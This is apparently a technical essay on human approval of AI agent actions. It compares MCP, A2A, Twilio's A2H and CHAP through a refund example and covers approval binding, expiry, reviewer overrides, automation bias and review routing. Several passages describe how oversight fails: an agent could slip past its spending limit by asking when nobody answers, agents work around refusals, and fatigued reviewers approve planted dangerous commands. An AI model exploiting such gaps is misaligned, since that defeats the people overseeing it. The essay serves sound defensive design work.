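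A second interrupted state, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, looks closer to what the refund needs, but its meaning is not settled. The 2025 version of the A2A specification described it as the state for an agent that needs further credentials in the middle of a task, such as a login to another system. Google Cloud's definition still refers to authentication, which means proving who someone is. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, treats the state as a request for authorisation, which means permission to act. Under that interpretation, the request travels back along the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide.

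AGNTCY adds that version 1.0 explicitly leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it. That is reasonable for a protocol that has to serve many kinds of agents, but it means the company must settle most of what an auditor would ask about, such as whether Alice's permission covered only $80 or any credit on this order, and whether it was still valid the next morning.

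### Twilio's A2H: a message to a phone

Twilio sells software for sending text messages, email and calls, and its protocol starts from the problem of reaching a person who isn't at the screen. Twilio's *Introducing A2H* (2026) defines five kinds of message, which it calls intents:

| Intent | Purpose | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| `INFORM` | Notify, with no answer expected | "The courier has confirmed the damage" |
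| `COLLECT` | Gather structured data | "Which card should get the credit?" |
| `AUTHORIZE` | Request approval, with proof of identity | "Credit $80 for order 7719?" |
| `ESCALATE` | Pass the conversation to human support | A colleague takes over from the agent |
| `RESULT` | Report that the task is done | "The credit has gone out" |

The agent sends the intent to a gateway, a service that chooses the channel, delivers the message, tries another channel if the first fails, and collects the evidence. For the $80, the central part of the request would be:

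```json
{
  "type": "AUTHORIZE",
  "agent_id": "did:web:refunds.example.com",
  "principal_id": "did:example:alice",
  "channel": {
    "type": "sms",
    "address": "tel:+15555550100",
    "render": {
      "title": "Approve credit",
      "body": "Credit $80 for order 7719?"
    }
  },
  "authorize": {
    "action": "issue_credit",
    "assurance": "passkey.webauthn.v1",
    "ttl_sec": 300
  }
}
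```

The `assurance` line specifies a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on Alice's phone or computer that she typically unlocks with a fingerprint or a PIN. The last line sets the request to expire after 300 seconds. In Twilio's demonstration, the person gets a link, opens it and approves with the passkey. The gateway then sends the agent a signed `RESPONSE` with evidence of the approval, and the agent can go ahead. Anyone who keeps the response can check it later.

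This is the only one of the three designs in which the request names the person and the answer includes proof of who gave it. The first version doesn't support approval by several people, which Twilio plans for version 2.0, so Bob and Carol's joint decision would need two separate requests and code to combine them. Twilio has also yet to add a way to withdraw an approval or to give a standing approval with conditions, which is roughly what the agent's $50 allowance is.

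Twilio also offers the intents as MCP tools, so an agent can call `human_authorize()` as it would any other tool. The call blocks until Alice answers. This is tolerable with a five-minute limit, but when an approval may take until Monday, blocking brings back much of the difficulty that MCP's redesign removed.

### The three designs compared

| | MCP (July 2026) | A2A 1.0 | Twilio's A2H 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
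| Who gets the question | Whoever is using the application that made the call | The calling agent, which may pass it to a person | The person whom the request names |
| How that person proves her identity | Through her login to the server, where there is one | Left to implementers | By the method in the request, such as a passkey |
| Expiry | The specification recommends a short one, inside `requestState` | Left to implementers | A lifetime in seconds in the request |
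| What silence means | No second call arrives, so the action doesn't happen | The task stays interrupted | The request lapses, and the agent's next step is up to its developer |
| What evidence returns | The action and the contents of the form | A message in whatever form the two agents use | A signed response with proof of identity |

For a reviewer who sits at the help desk, MCP's design is probably enough, since her login already identifies her and the company can log her answers. Twilio's design suits an approver who is elsewhere, but it requires running or renting a gateway. A2A's waiting state is useful mainly for keeping a task open between companies, and the approval itself has to come from another mechanism.

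The weakness in the evidence row also appears outside these protocols. Schrock (2026), in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, finds it in the formats that developers are drafting to record what agents do. These formats reserve a place for the human authorisation but don't specify what belongs in it.

### Whisper: a question with a default

None of the three gives silence a meaning that the agent can act on. CHAP's `whisper` profile does. The question comes with a fixed set of answers, and if nobody picks one before the deadline, the default applies. In Shahid and colleagues' sample log, the support agent asks Alice whether to offer a refund or a replacement before it has drafted anything, and she chooses the refund. With illustrative field names inside `params`, the question might look like this:

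```json
{
  "method": "whisper.ask",
  "from": "agent:triage-bot#v3.2",
  "to": "human:alice@example.org",
  "params": {
    "question": "Refund or replacement for order 7719?",
    "options": ["refund", "replacement"],
    "default": "refund",
    "answer_within_sec": 600
  }
}
```

Shahid and colleagues distinguish a whisper from a review because the agent has not finished the work yet, and from chat because the answer has a fixed form. In their other example, a customer with two open orders asks to cancel one without making clear which. The agent could guess, or it could finish a draft and send it for review. A whisper avoids both and takes Alice a few seconds to answer.

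The default is harmless in the refund example because the customer asked for a refund and the agent is only writing a draft. Alice will see the draft before any money moves, so she can still correct it if she misses the whisper.

A default is much harder to justify if it takes effect when the person doesn't answer. A sensible test is whether the agent could have chosen that option without asking. It can issue a $40 credit on its own, so a whisper gives Alice a chance to improve the decision, and she loses nothing by not answering. An $80 credit is over the agent's $50 limit and needs her approval. If silence counted as approval, the agent could get around the limit by asking at three in the morning, when Alice is away from her desk. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, such a default would move the decision from level five to level six, leaving Alice with only a veto.

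Doing nothing is not always a safe default. If a customer wants to cancel an order and the van leaves at five, doing nothing sends the parcel. A better default is the option that would be easier to undo if it turned out to be wrong, perhaps holding the order until someone answers. If no option is both easy to undo and within the agent's authority, the question should have no default and should go to somebody else when the deadline passes.

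As Alice gets busier, the defaults will settle more questions, without anyone having decided that they should. A company can at least notice this happening if its log records answers and lapses separately. If 70 per cent of whispers lapse, people aren't really taking part in those decisions.

Okutomi has a stricter rule for actions that wait for a condition. When a timer runs out, the system may check the condition again, but the timer doesn't satisfy it. So a payment that needs Alice's approval can't go ahead just because time has passed, and a slow reply doesn't count as a failure by Alice. Several responses can refer to the same question, and each can be interim or final, so the history can record "probably a refund, let me check" as an interim response.

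### Approval of what, exactly?

Suppose Alice approves the $80 credit at 10:02. At 10:05 the agent rereads the customer's message, decides that ten items were broken, not one, and changes the amount to $800. If the system has stored only "credit for order 7719: approved", it now pays $800, even though Alice can approve only up to $100. This can happen without fraud or a break-in, because the system tied her approval to the order instead of the amount.

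To prevent this, the company decides which details define the action, such as the tool, the amount, the currency, the customer and the order. When the system asks Alice, it computes a hash of those details and stores it with her answer. Just before paying, it computes the hash again from the payment it is about to make. The hashes for $80 and $800 differ, so the system stops the payment and the agent has to ask again. The new question can't go to Alice alone, because $800 is above her limit.

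The risk in MCP is that the second call contains the amount again, so an application could attach Alice's approval of $80 to a call for $800. The specification therefore recommends that `requestState` include the user's identity, a short expiry and a hash of the important details of the original call, and that the server reject a second call that doesn't match. Where `requestState` affects authorisation, the server must also make any alteration to it detectable. Only this last protection is mandatory, so a server that leaves out the hash could comply with the specification and still accept Alice's $80 approval for the $800 call.

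Okutomi's draft is stricter, because it applies the hash check from the case of Alice on the train to every human decision that the system accepts. A correction that changes what the system will do is a new operation, with its own identifier and hash and fresh proof of authority. Under that rule, the $800 credit is a different request that nobody has approved. This is the right rule for payments, though few systems probably follow it yet.

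Both leave the company to decide which details matter. If the hash covers every character of the case, correcting a typing error in the reply to the customer cancels Alice's approval, and she has to approve the case again. If this happens often, she may start approving cases without checking them. If the hash leaves out the recipient, the credit could go to a different customer under the same approval. For the refund, the amount, currency, recipient and order seem essential, and Alice could approve the wording of the reply separately.

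The price Alice saw also has to match what the system pays. In Twilio's published example, the text for the person describes a flight from San Francisco to New York for $450, while the field for the machine contains only `book_flight`. Signing the whole message would protect the price, but the booking program would have to extract it from a sentence. It is safer to put the price in its own field and generate the sentence from that field, so that the person and the program get the same number.

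The approval also has to come from a particular person. Alice can approve the $100 because of who she is, so if she forwards the link to Dan and he presses the button, the system should not count his approval as hers. A passkey helps, as does MCP's requirement to check who opens a page in URL mode.

### Expiry, single use and safe retry

An approval that was right at 10:02 may be wrong by Friday if the courier has delivered a replacement and the customer no longer needs the refund. Körbächer gives this as the reason for an expiry, since permission can otherwise last longer than the facts and consent it was based on. It helps to distinguish how long Alice has to answer from how long her answer stays valid. A single number, such as Twilio's 300 seconds, doesn't show which period it limits. For the refund, a day to answer and fifteen minutes to pay would be reasonable. But expiry shouldn't interrupt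 a payment already under way. In Okutomi's draft, the end of a session blocks new authorisations but doesn't stop an action the system has already accepted.

Within those fifteen minutes, the same approval could still be used to pay $80 twice, because both times the hash matches, the right person is approving and the time hasn't run out. MCP's specification states that its recommended checks don't guarantee single use, and requires a server that needs this guarantee to enforce it itself. In practice, the server gives each approval a number and records when it has used that number. The server therefore has to keep some memory between calls, which the July redesign was meant to make unnecessary. Körbächer responds that only operations such as payments and deletions need this memory, since looking up an order twice does no harm.

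Single-use approvals complicate retries. Suppose the server pays the $80 refund and the connection drops before the receipt gets back. The application can't tell whether the payment went through. If it sends the call again and the server just rejects the used approval, the agent may tell the customer that the refund failed when the money is already on its way. A safe retry returns the original receipt without paying again, and programmers call such an operation idempotent. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that every resumed MCP call is a retry, and quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

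The server therefore needs an identifier that stays the same across retries. MCP's request numbers won't work because a retry must have a different number from the original call, but the server can put its own identifier inside `requestState`. In Okutomi's draft, the event identifier that Alice's agent reuses after the tunnel also lets the receiver return the earlier result. CHAP's coordinators must reject any message whose identifier they have seen before. This prevents the duplicate, but the sender has to read the log to find out what happened to the first message.

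If the server marks the approval as used and then crashes before paying, Alice has approved a credit that the customer never gets. If it pays first and crashes before marking the approval, it may pay again on the next attempt. Both steps should therefore succeed or fail together. In August 2026, Okutomi's public code did not yet ensure this when it stored an approved operation. The problem is harder when the money moves through an outside bank, because the server can't include the bank's payment in its own transaction. If the bank's system accepts an identifier, the server can send the same one with each attempt so that the bank can recognise a repeated payment. Otherwise, the server should find out whether the first $80 went out before trying again.

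## What a reviewer can answer, and whether review works

An approval can cover the right amount, come from the right person and arrive in time, and still be a bad decision. Alice needs a way to tell the system what she thinks of the $80, and the company needs reason to believe she thought about it.

If the system lets her answer only yes or no, she can't change the refund to $120. Approving the draft pays an amount she considers too low, while rejecting it discards a draft that was mostly right and tells the agent only that something was wrong. She may end up rejecting the draft and paying the customer by hand, which leaves a rejected refund in one system and a paid one in another.

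### Five answers

CHAP's `review` profile gives her five answers. In version 0.3 of the draft, Shahid and colleagues define what each one does to the task:

| Answer | When Alice might use it | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | $80 is right | It completes with the agent's draft as the result |
| Reject | The company owes this customer nothing | It ends as declined, or goes back to the agent if she asks for a revision |
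| Override | She wants to pay $120 | It completes with her version as the result |
| Abstain | The customer is her cousin | It stays unsettled until someone escalates it or requests a new review |
| Escalate | She suspects fraud | It passes to another person or group and stays unsettled |

If the review's rule calls for two approvals, the task stays open after the first.

An override completes the task even when the new amount is above Alice's limit. In the sample log for the refund, Alice's override finishes the draft but releases no money, because the coordinator treats the payment as a separate task and assigns it only after Bob and Carol have voted. If a company put the draft and the payment into one task, her override would complete the $120 refund before anyone had voted on it.

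The reviewer's answer also has to change what the agent does next. Brightbeam's *chap-ag2* package connects CHAP to AG2, a framework for building agents. With current versions of AG2, an approval runs the agent's tool call as the model wrote it, an override runs it with the reviewer's values, and a rejection or abstention runs nothing. Older versions can run only what the model wrote, so when a reviewer overrides a call, the package blocks it and shows the agent the reviewer's version, and the agent has to make the call again. If Alice changed $80 to $120, she would then get a request to approve $120.

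A rejection is more useful with a reason. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, a software developer's guide (Holloran, 2026), recommends giving the agent a short reason, such as "amount exceeds order total", so that it corrects the call instead of repeating it. CHAP has a comment field for this, but reviewers can leave it empty.

### The override record

With illustrative values, Alice's override would look like this:

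```json
{
  "method": "decide.override",
  "params": {
    "task_id": "tsk_7719",
    "from": "human:alice@example.org",
    "logical_id": "refund_7719",
    "approved_artefact_digest": "sha256:3ce1...",
    "diff": [
      { "op": "replace", "path": "/credit_usd", "value": 120 },
      { "op": "replace", "path": "/reply/opening",
        "value": "I'm so sorry your order arrived broken." }
    ],
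    "rationale": "Goodwill adjustment",
    "tags": ["credit-raised", "tone-warmed"],
    "intent_preserved": false
  }
}
```

The `diff` lists the reviewer's changes in a standard format called JSON Patch. Each line gives a place in the draft and its new content, so a program can count how often reviewers change the credit without comparing thousands of letters.

The difference doesn't include the old amount, $80, so an auditor has to find it in the agent's original draft, which `approved_artefact_digest` identifies by its hash. If the agent replaces that draft while Alice is typing, the coordinator rejects her override. `approved_artefact_digest` is optional, so a company that wants this protection has to make it compulsory. The `logical_id` marks the $80 draft and the $120 draft as two versions of the same refund.

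CHAP requires a `rationale` for every override because the difference shows what changed but not why. "Goodwill adjustment" meets the requirement, but an auditor would learn very little from it. In a similar example from Shahid and colleagues, the reviewer explains that the customer has been with the company for eight years and has had repeated failures, facts that somebody could check. The tags are short labels that the company chooses in advance so that it can count them later.

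### Did Alice change the decision?

The last field, `intent_preserved`, is true if the reviewer kept the agent's decision but expressed it better, and false if she made a different decision. CHAP doesn't check the value, so the company has to decide what counts as preserving intent.

One can argue for true in Alice's case, since the agent decided to apologise and give a credit, and she did both. But her $120 credit is a different commitment from the agent's $80 credit, and it needs two more people's approval.

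In the CHAP paper's examples, a developer who downgrades an agent's code comment from "warning" to "info" sets the flag to true, while a law partner who raises a liability cap from 12 months' fees to 24 sets it to false. The developer's choice is questionable, since deciding that a warning is no problem seems like a new decision. Alice's change is closer to the partner's, so false seems right. A workable rule would be to use false whenever the edit changes what somebody receives or who has to approve it.

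The value matters because the two kinds of override need different fixes. If reviewers mostly reword, the agent is reaching acceptable decisions but presenting them badly. If they mostly replace, its decisions are wrong, perhaps because the policy is unclear. Marking Alice's edit as true would lead the company to fix its letter templates instead of the cause of the wrong decision.

Still, setting the flag to false is not quite accurate either. The flag covers the whole override, including the warmer opening, which really was rewording. It also marks the $80 as a bad decision, although the agent may have applied the refund rules correctly and Alice may just have chosen to be kind. The tags can make up for some of this.

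When *chap-ag2* records an edit that somebody made in another program, it sets the flag to true by default, so the value may go undiscussed. A refund desk that kept this default would log every changed amount as a change of wording.

### Abstention is different from silence

Suppose an hour has passed since the agent asked about the $80, and there is no decision. If Alice declined to decide because she recognised her cousin's name, the company should ask Bob. If she is at lunch, it should wait. If the deadline expired, it should reconsider its deadlines, and if the request never reached her screen, it should repair the software. If the log records "no response" in all four cases, the company can't tell which of these to do.

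For this reason Shahid and colleagues require that "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from silence, timeout, failure and an agent's uncertain guess. Alice must give a reason when she abstains. She could avoid the case by rejecting the draft, but a rejection is a judgment on the work and would count against an agent that had done nothing wrong.

The agent's behaviour also depends on whether the reviewer refused or just didn't answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents are built to look for another way after a refusal. An agent that mistakes silence for a refusal may therefore start working around a decision that nobody has made. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that runs agents and their tools, states that when someone stops the agent, the software should withdraw every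 open request and tell the model that nobody refused. *chap-ag2* also withdraws the request when a review times out, so that a late click can't approve something the agent has stopped waiting for.

Agents can also abstain, for instance because the evidence is insufficient, two policies conflict or the case is outside their authority. A rising abstention rate may mean that the agent lacks a tool or that the policy has a gap. With human reviewers, it may also mean that they are using abstention to avoid hard cases. The reasons they give should help a manager tell which explanation applies.

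In a group vote, CHAP records an abstention but counts it for neither side, and it leaves out votes that nobody cast. If the rule requires everyone's approval, Carol's abstention blocks the $120 just as a no would, but Bob can see that she didn't object to the amount.

### Using overrides to improve the agent

Shahid and colleagues see four uses for override records: showing an auditor what changed, giving the agent's developers a corrected example instead of only a rejection, revealing unclear policies, and showing where the agent and the staff keep disagreeing.

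Brightbeam's sample report covers an agent that reviews one developer's code. Of 47 overrides, 31 have the tag "false-positive", and 22 have a tag for misreading a pattern in the programming framework. From those tags, the developer can see what to fix in the agent's next set of instructions. Brightbeam also publishes a package called `brevet`, which turns corrections into proposed rules. A named person must approve each rule, and the company can withdraw it later.

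That approval step is sensible, because an override is only one person's opinion. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can be inconsistent, biased, rushed or bound by local habits. In their sample report, all 47 overrides come from the same developer. If that developer is wrong about the warnings, the agent will learn the same mistake. At the refund desk, an agent trained on Alice's edits would become generous, and one trained on Dan's might not. Before training an agent on either reviewer's edits, the company could give Alice and Dan the same 50 cases and see how often they make the same change.

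Overrides also leave out the mistakes that nobody noticed. When Alice approves a bad draft without reading it, the draft counts as a success in the data. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes this point about tools that learn permissions from past choices: repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

### Do people read what they approve?

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt an automated system's advice without checking it. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the tendency to how people divide their attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts. Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, until people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

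Expertise does little to protect against automation bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with an AI system's help. When the system's recommendations were systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the recommendations didn't remove the effect.

The best data on approval fatigue come from coding agents, which ask for permission frequently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. That figure alone is little evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are harmless and should be approved.

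In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

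An automatic checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked six that it had let through. Adding human review to the checker would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943.

These results call for some caution, partly because Anthropic used them to justify making auto mode the default in its own product. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Some of the decline may also come from people who click quickly making up more of the testers who reach 50 prompts. But even if real developers caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

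*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A few reports involved both problems.

We can't conclude that Alice catches 13.6 per cent of bad refunds, because a letter and a dollar amount are much easier to judge than a line of code. In Anthropic's own data, users refuse only 3 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that ease of judging matters. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but people at least seem to read the plans. The decline over a long session is the finding most likely to carry over to a refund desk.

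### Interfaces that make reviewers look

One response is to improve what the reviewer sees. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. Richer displays, such as before-and-after comparisons, are mostly used for file edits.

Who writes the text also matters. If the agent describes its own action, it can give a calm explanation for a dangerous command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore puts the checking software's warning above the agent's words. Holloran would have the company's own code calculate the action's effect from the order database, so that the reviewer sees "Refund $940.00 of $94.00". Alice would notice that error immediately, whereas "I'm processing the customer's refund" would hide it. This is good advice, though Holloran offers no measurements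 to support it.

Another response is the cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can continue. In some versions, the person judges the case before seeing the AI's answer, and in others the step comes after the answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the second kind with 214 people online. Each participant reviewed five AI-written drafts along with the AI's plan for writing them. Three of the drafts contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a step in the plan changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

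People in the assumptions group accepted flawed drafts least often and people in the what-if group most often. That difference was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). The assumptions group did not differ significantly from the group with no extra step, which is the relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to add a step.

The result reversed direction in a second analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. The odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the group with no extra step. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively without adding mental effort. They found no significant difference in effort between the groups, but the evidence that the questions reduce overreliance is too weak to justify building them into a protocol.

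Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, but the group that received them accepted the largest number of flawed drafts, so asking reviewers which design they like is a poor way to choose one. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people consider why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance. The most effective versions tended to frustrate people.

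### What a protocol can require

A protocol can't make Alice think, but it can require evidence that is hard to produce without some thinking. There are four obvious candidates:

| Requirement | What it shows | How a reviewer could get around it | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How long the case was on her screen | Leave it open and do something else | A minimum time slows easy cases, and staff may resent the timing |
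| Evidence opened | Whether she opened the order history | Open it and close it again | Extra clicks, and software that tracks each source |
| Reasons given | What she says she relied on | Paste the same sentence each time | Perhaps 20 seconds a case |
| Seeded test cases | How many planted errors she catches | Learn to recognise the fakes | Somebody has to write realistic ones, and she has to review them |

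If Alice reviews 200 drafts a day and takes twenty seconds to give reasons for each, she will spend over an hour a day on reasons, and she will probably take some of that time from reading the drafts.

CHAP currently requires a rationale for an override and a reason for an abstention, but neither for an approval. Approving is therefore the least work, which gives a hurried reviewer with a slight doubt a motive to approve. If every approval required a reason, reviewers would mostly write "fine". Asking for a reason on a random tenth of approvals would take Alice about seven minutes a day and might do nearly as much good.

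Of the four, only seeded cases measure whether she catches mistakes. If the company plants four mistakes a day, such as an $80 credit on a $30 order, it will have 80 results after 20 working days. If she catches 60 per cent of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell her apart from someone who catches 14 per cent, but not from someone who catches 65 per cent.

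Anthropic's method of swapping the text on a real request would not suit the refund desk, because the text on Alice's screen should match the payment behind it. A separate task that cannot pay anyone would be safer. CHAP has no provision for test cases, but its `modes` profile includes a shadow stage that records an agent's output without delivering it. This might work if Alice's screen doesn't reveal that the task is in the shadow stage. The log would also have to mark the case as a test afterwards, or an auditor will find that Alice approved a refund on an order that never existed. The company should tell its reviewers that it plants test cases, though it can't tell them which ones.

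None of these requirements gives Alice more time or more power. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts and argue that oversight works only if the responsible person can intervene, can find out what is happening, has the authority to act and has procedures to follow. If Alice's catch rate falls every afternoon, the most likely remedy is to send her fewer cases. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who grow more likely to approve with each prompt, and found that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter. The rate at which these simulated reviewers tire is an assumption, so a company would have to measure the rate for its own reviewers.

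## Which cases go to a person

To send Alice fewer cases, the company needs a routing rule to choose which ones she gets. At the refund desk, the rule determines whether a draft gets a full review from her, gets a quick spot check or goes straight to the customer.

CHAP's Core carries the signals such a rule needs. A task can include its criticality, deadline, risk tier and maximum cost. The agent's draft can include a confidence score, the name of the model that wrote it, and the time and cost of producing it. The `routing` profile then records which signals the operator's rule used, which policy it applied, the outcome and the reason, so an auditor can find out why nobody reviewed a particular credit.

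The rule itself is up to the operator, because the right amount of review depends on what a mistake costs and how good the reviewers are, and both differ between companies. Shahid and colleagues do give an example. Their rule makes these checks in order and stops at the first one that applies:

| Check | Review |
|---|---|
| The workspace is in shadow mode | None, because the output is only recorded |
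| The workspace is in trial mode | Full |
| Criticality is high or critical | Full |
| Confidence is below 0.70 | Full |
| Confidence is below 0.85 | Spot check |
| None of the above | None, or a random sample |

Suppose the agent drafts the $80 credit with a confidence of 0.92, the criticality is medium and the workspace is in production. Under this rule, the draft would probably go out without review, even though the agent is allowed to grant only up to $50 on its own. Being confident doesn't give the agent more authority, so the company has to enforce the limit separately and let it override the routing rule. The routing rule should apply only where the company is free to choose whether a person reviews the draft.

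### When a review is worth its cost

A short calculation shows where the cut-off should be. Let p be the probability that the agent gets a case wrong, h the probability that Alice gets it wrong, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of her review. If the draft goes out without review, the expected loss is p × L. If Alice decides, the expected cost is h × L + c. Sending her the case is cheaper when

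p × L > h × L + c

and dividing both sides by L gives

p > h + c/L

Suppose Alice gets 4 per cent of cases wrong and each review costs $3 of her time. The last column compares the expected cost without and with her review for a draft with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

| Loss from a mistake | Send to Alice if p exceeds | Equivalent confidence | Draft with confidence 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
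| $20 | 19% | 0.81 | Goes out ($2.00 against $3.80) |
| $120 | 6.5% | 0.935 | Goes to Alice ($12.00 against $7.80) |
| $1,000 | 4.3% | 0.957 | Goes to Alice ($100.00 against $43.00) |

One fixed confidence cut-off therefore can't suit all cases. With these numbers, stopping review at 0.85 is right only if a mistake costs about $27. If mistakes cost less, Alice checks cases that aren't worth her time, and if they cost more, the company skips reviews that would have saved it money.

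Wrongly refusing someone a $20 credit may lose a customer who would have brought in $1,000. None of the CHAP signals above gives the size of this loss, since the cost fields cover the cost of doing the work. An operator could attach a dollar amount to each level of criticality, or estimate the loss from the customer's records.

The threshold never falls below 4 per cent, however large the loss, because if the agent is less likely than Alice to get a case wrong, her review makes the expected result worse and also costs $3.

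### What the rule assumes

The rule needs calibrated confidence scores, meaning scores that match how often the drafts are right. CHAP doesn't guarantee calibration, so the company has to compare scores with outcomes, including for drafts that the rule would let through. Otherwise the company can't check the high scores, where it relies on the agent most.

The check also needs many cases. If 20 of 400 sampled drafts are wrong, the error rate is 5 per cent, give or take about 2 percentage points. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the agent is above or below a threshold of 4.3 or 6.5 per cent.

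Poor calibration can make routing much worse. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) simulated a model whose confidence was off by enough to turn a true 90 per cent into 77 or 96 per cent. The paper's method for finding cases worth reviewing then flagged about half of the cases in which review was worthless. Scores may also be much less informative in a new setting. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored 0.63 in an outside evaluation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

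The rule also uses the same loss, L, for every kind of mistake. But paying a fraudster and refusing an honest customer usually cost different amounts, and the difference can determine whether Alice's opinion is useful.

Suppose the agent estimates a 10 per cent chance that a claim is false. Alice's review would either lower this to 5 per cent or raise it to 50 per cent. Refusing an honest customer costs the company $20 in lost business. If the credit is $10, the company should pay even at 50 per cent, because paying loses $5 on average and refusing loses $10. Neither result would change the decision, so her review has no value.

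If the credit is $80, her review can change the decision. When she estimates 50 per cent, paying loses $40 on average and refusing loses $10, so the company should refuse and save $30. She must arrive at 50 per cent in one case out of nine for her estimates to average the agent's 10 per cent. Her review therefore saves about $3.33 per case on average, slightly more than the $3 it costs.

Shah and colleagues define boundary regret as the loss from sticking with the model's action after learning what the person thinks. They prove that its average equals the value of consulting the person. They measured it with five radiologists, five chest conditions and 500 X-rays, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When all mistakes counted equally, the readings that added the most information also tended to be worth the most (an average correlation of 0.48). When a false alarm was treated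 as five times as bad as a missed disease, the readings had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, 97 per cent had no value on average.

Both calculations used the same readers and the same model, and only the losses differed. A company that sends Alice the cases where she is most likely to disagree with the agent could therefore waste much of her time.

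The rule also assumes that Alice has time to review every case above the threshold. If 300 cases a day qualify and she can review only 200, she should take the ones where review saves the most. Reviewing a case saves (p − h) × L − c. That is $17 for a case with a 6 per cent chance of a $1,000 mistake, but only $2.20 for one with a 30 per cent chance of a $20 mistake, even though the agent is much more likely to be wrong on the second case. Research on this problem includes *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which concerns language models and overloaded experts.

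Finally, the rule assumes that Alice decides each case afresh. If she only checks the agent's draft, automation bias may make her miss some of its mistakes. If she catches 60 per cent of the agent's mistakes and adds none of her own, her review saves 0.6 × p × L, and the threshold becomes c/(0.6 × L). For a $120 mistake, the threshold is then 4.2 per cent instead of 6.5 per cent. The company needs to know whether its reviewers decide cases afresh or only check drafts before it relies on either number.

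### Learning when to defer

A company can train a program to choose which cases go to a person instead of estimating p and h by hand, an approach called learning to defer. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues presented it in 2018 as a way to make people and AI together more accurate and fair. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag developed a method for jointly training the model that answers cases and the part that routes them. The training data are past cases, each with the right answer and the person's answer.

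*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. This is the cost rule with a review cost of zero, except that the program estimates Alice's chance of being right separately for each case. She may be excellent on broken goods and poor on customs charges, and an average error rate of 4 per cent would hide that.

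Most research in this field has simulated the human experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0 per cent of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9 per cent, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3 per cent. Standard learning to defer was right 92.0 per cent of the time, no better than the AI alone.

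Sun and colleagues then let the router also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent, with 38 per cent of cases going to a person. This is a large improvement, but the dataset was small, and they had to pool the radiologists into one average reader because different people had read different images. On two larger datasets, where they simulated the effect of the AI's guidance, standard deferral did beat the AI and the human readers, and the version with guidance did better still.

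In their results, a router given only the disease in question, without the X-ray or the AI's answer, also reached 97.5 per cent. For a refund desk with a small budget, a table of case types might do nearly as well as an elaborate model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) puts a rule of this kind in the prompt of a language model that acts as the router. The model sends questions to the AI by default, and to a person only if they match one of a few narrow patterns on which people do better.

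Mou and colleagues address another weakness, that a person's error rate changes during the day. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. Their program uses the time and, where available, whether the expert's recent answers were right. On chest X-rays, it raised the combined score of expert and model from 0.792 to 0.837, on the same scale as the sepsis model's 0.63.

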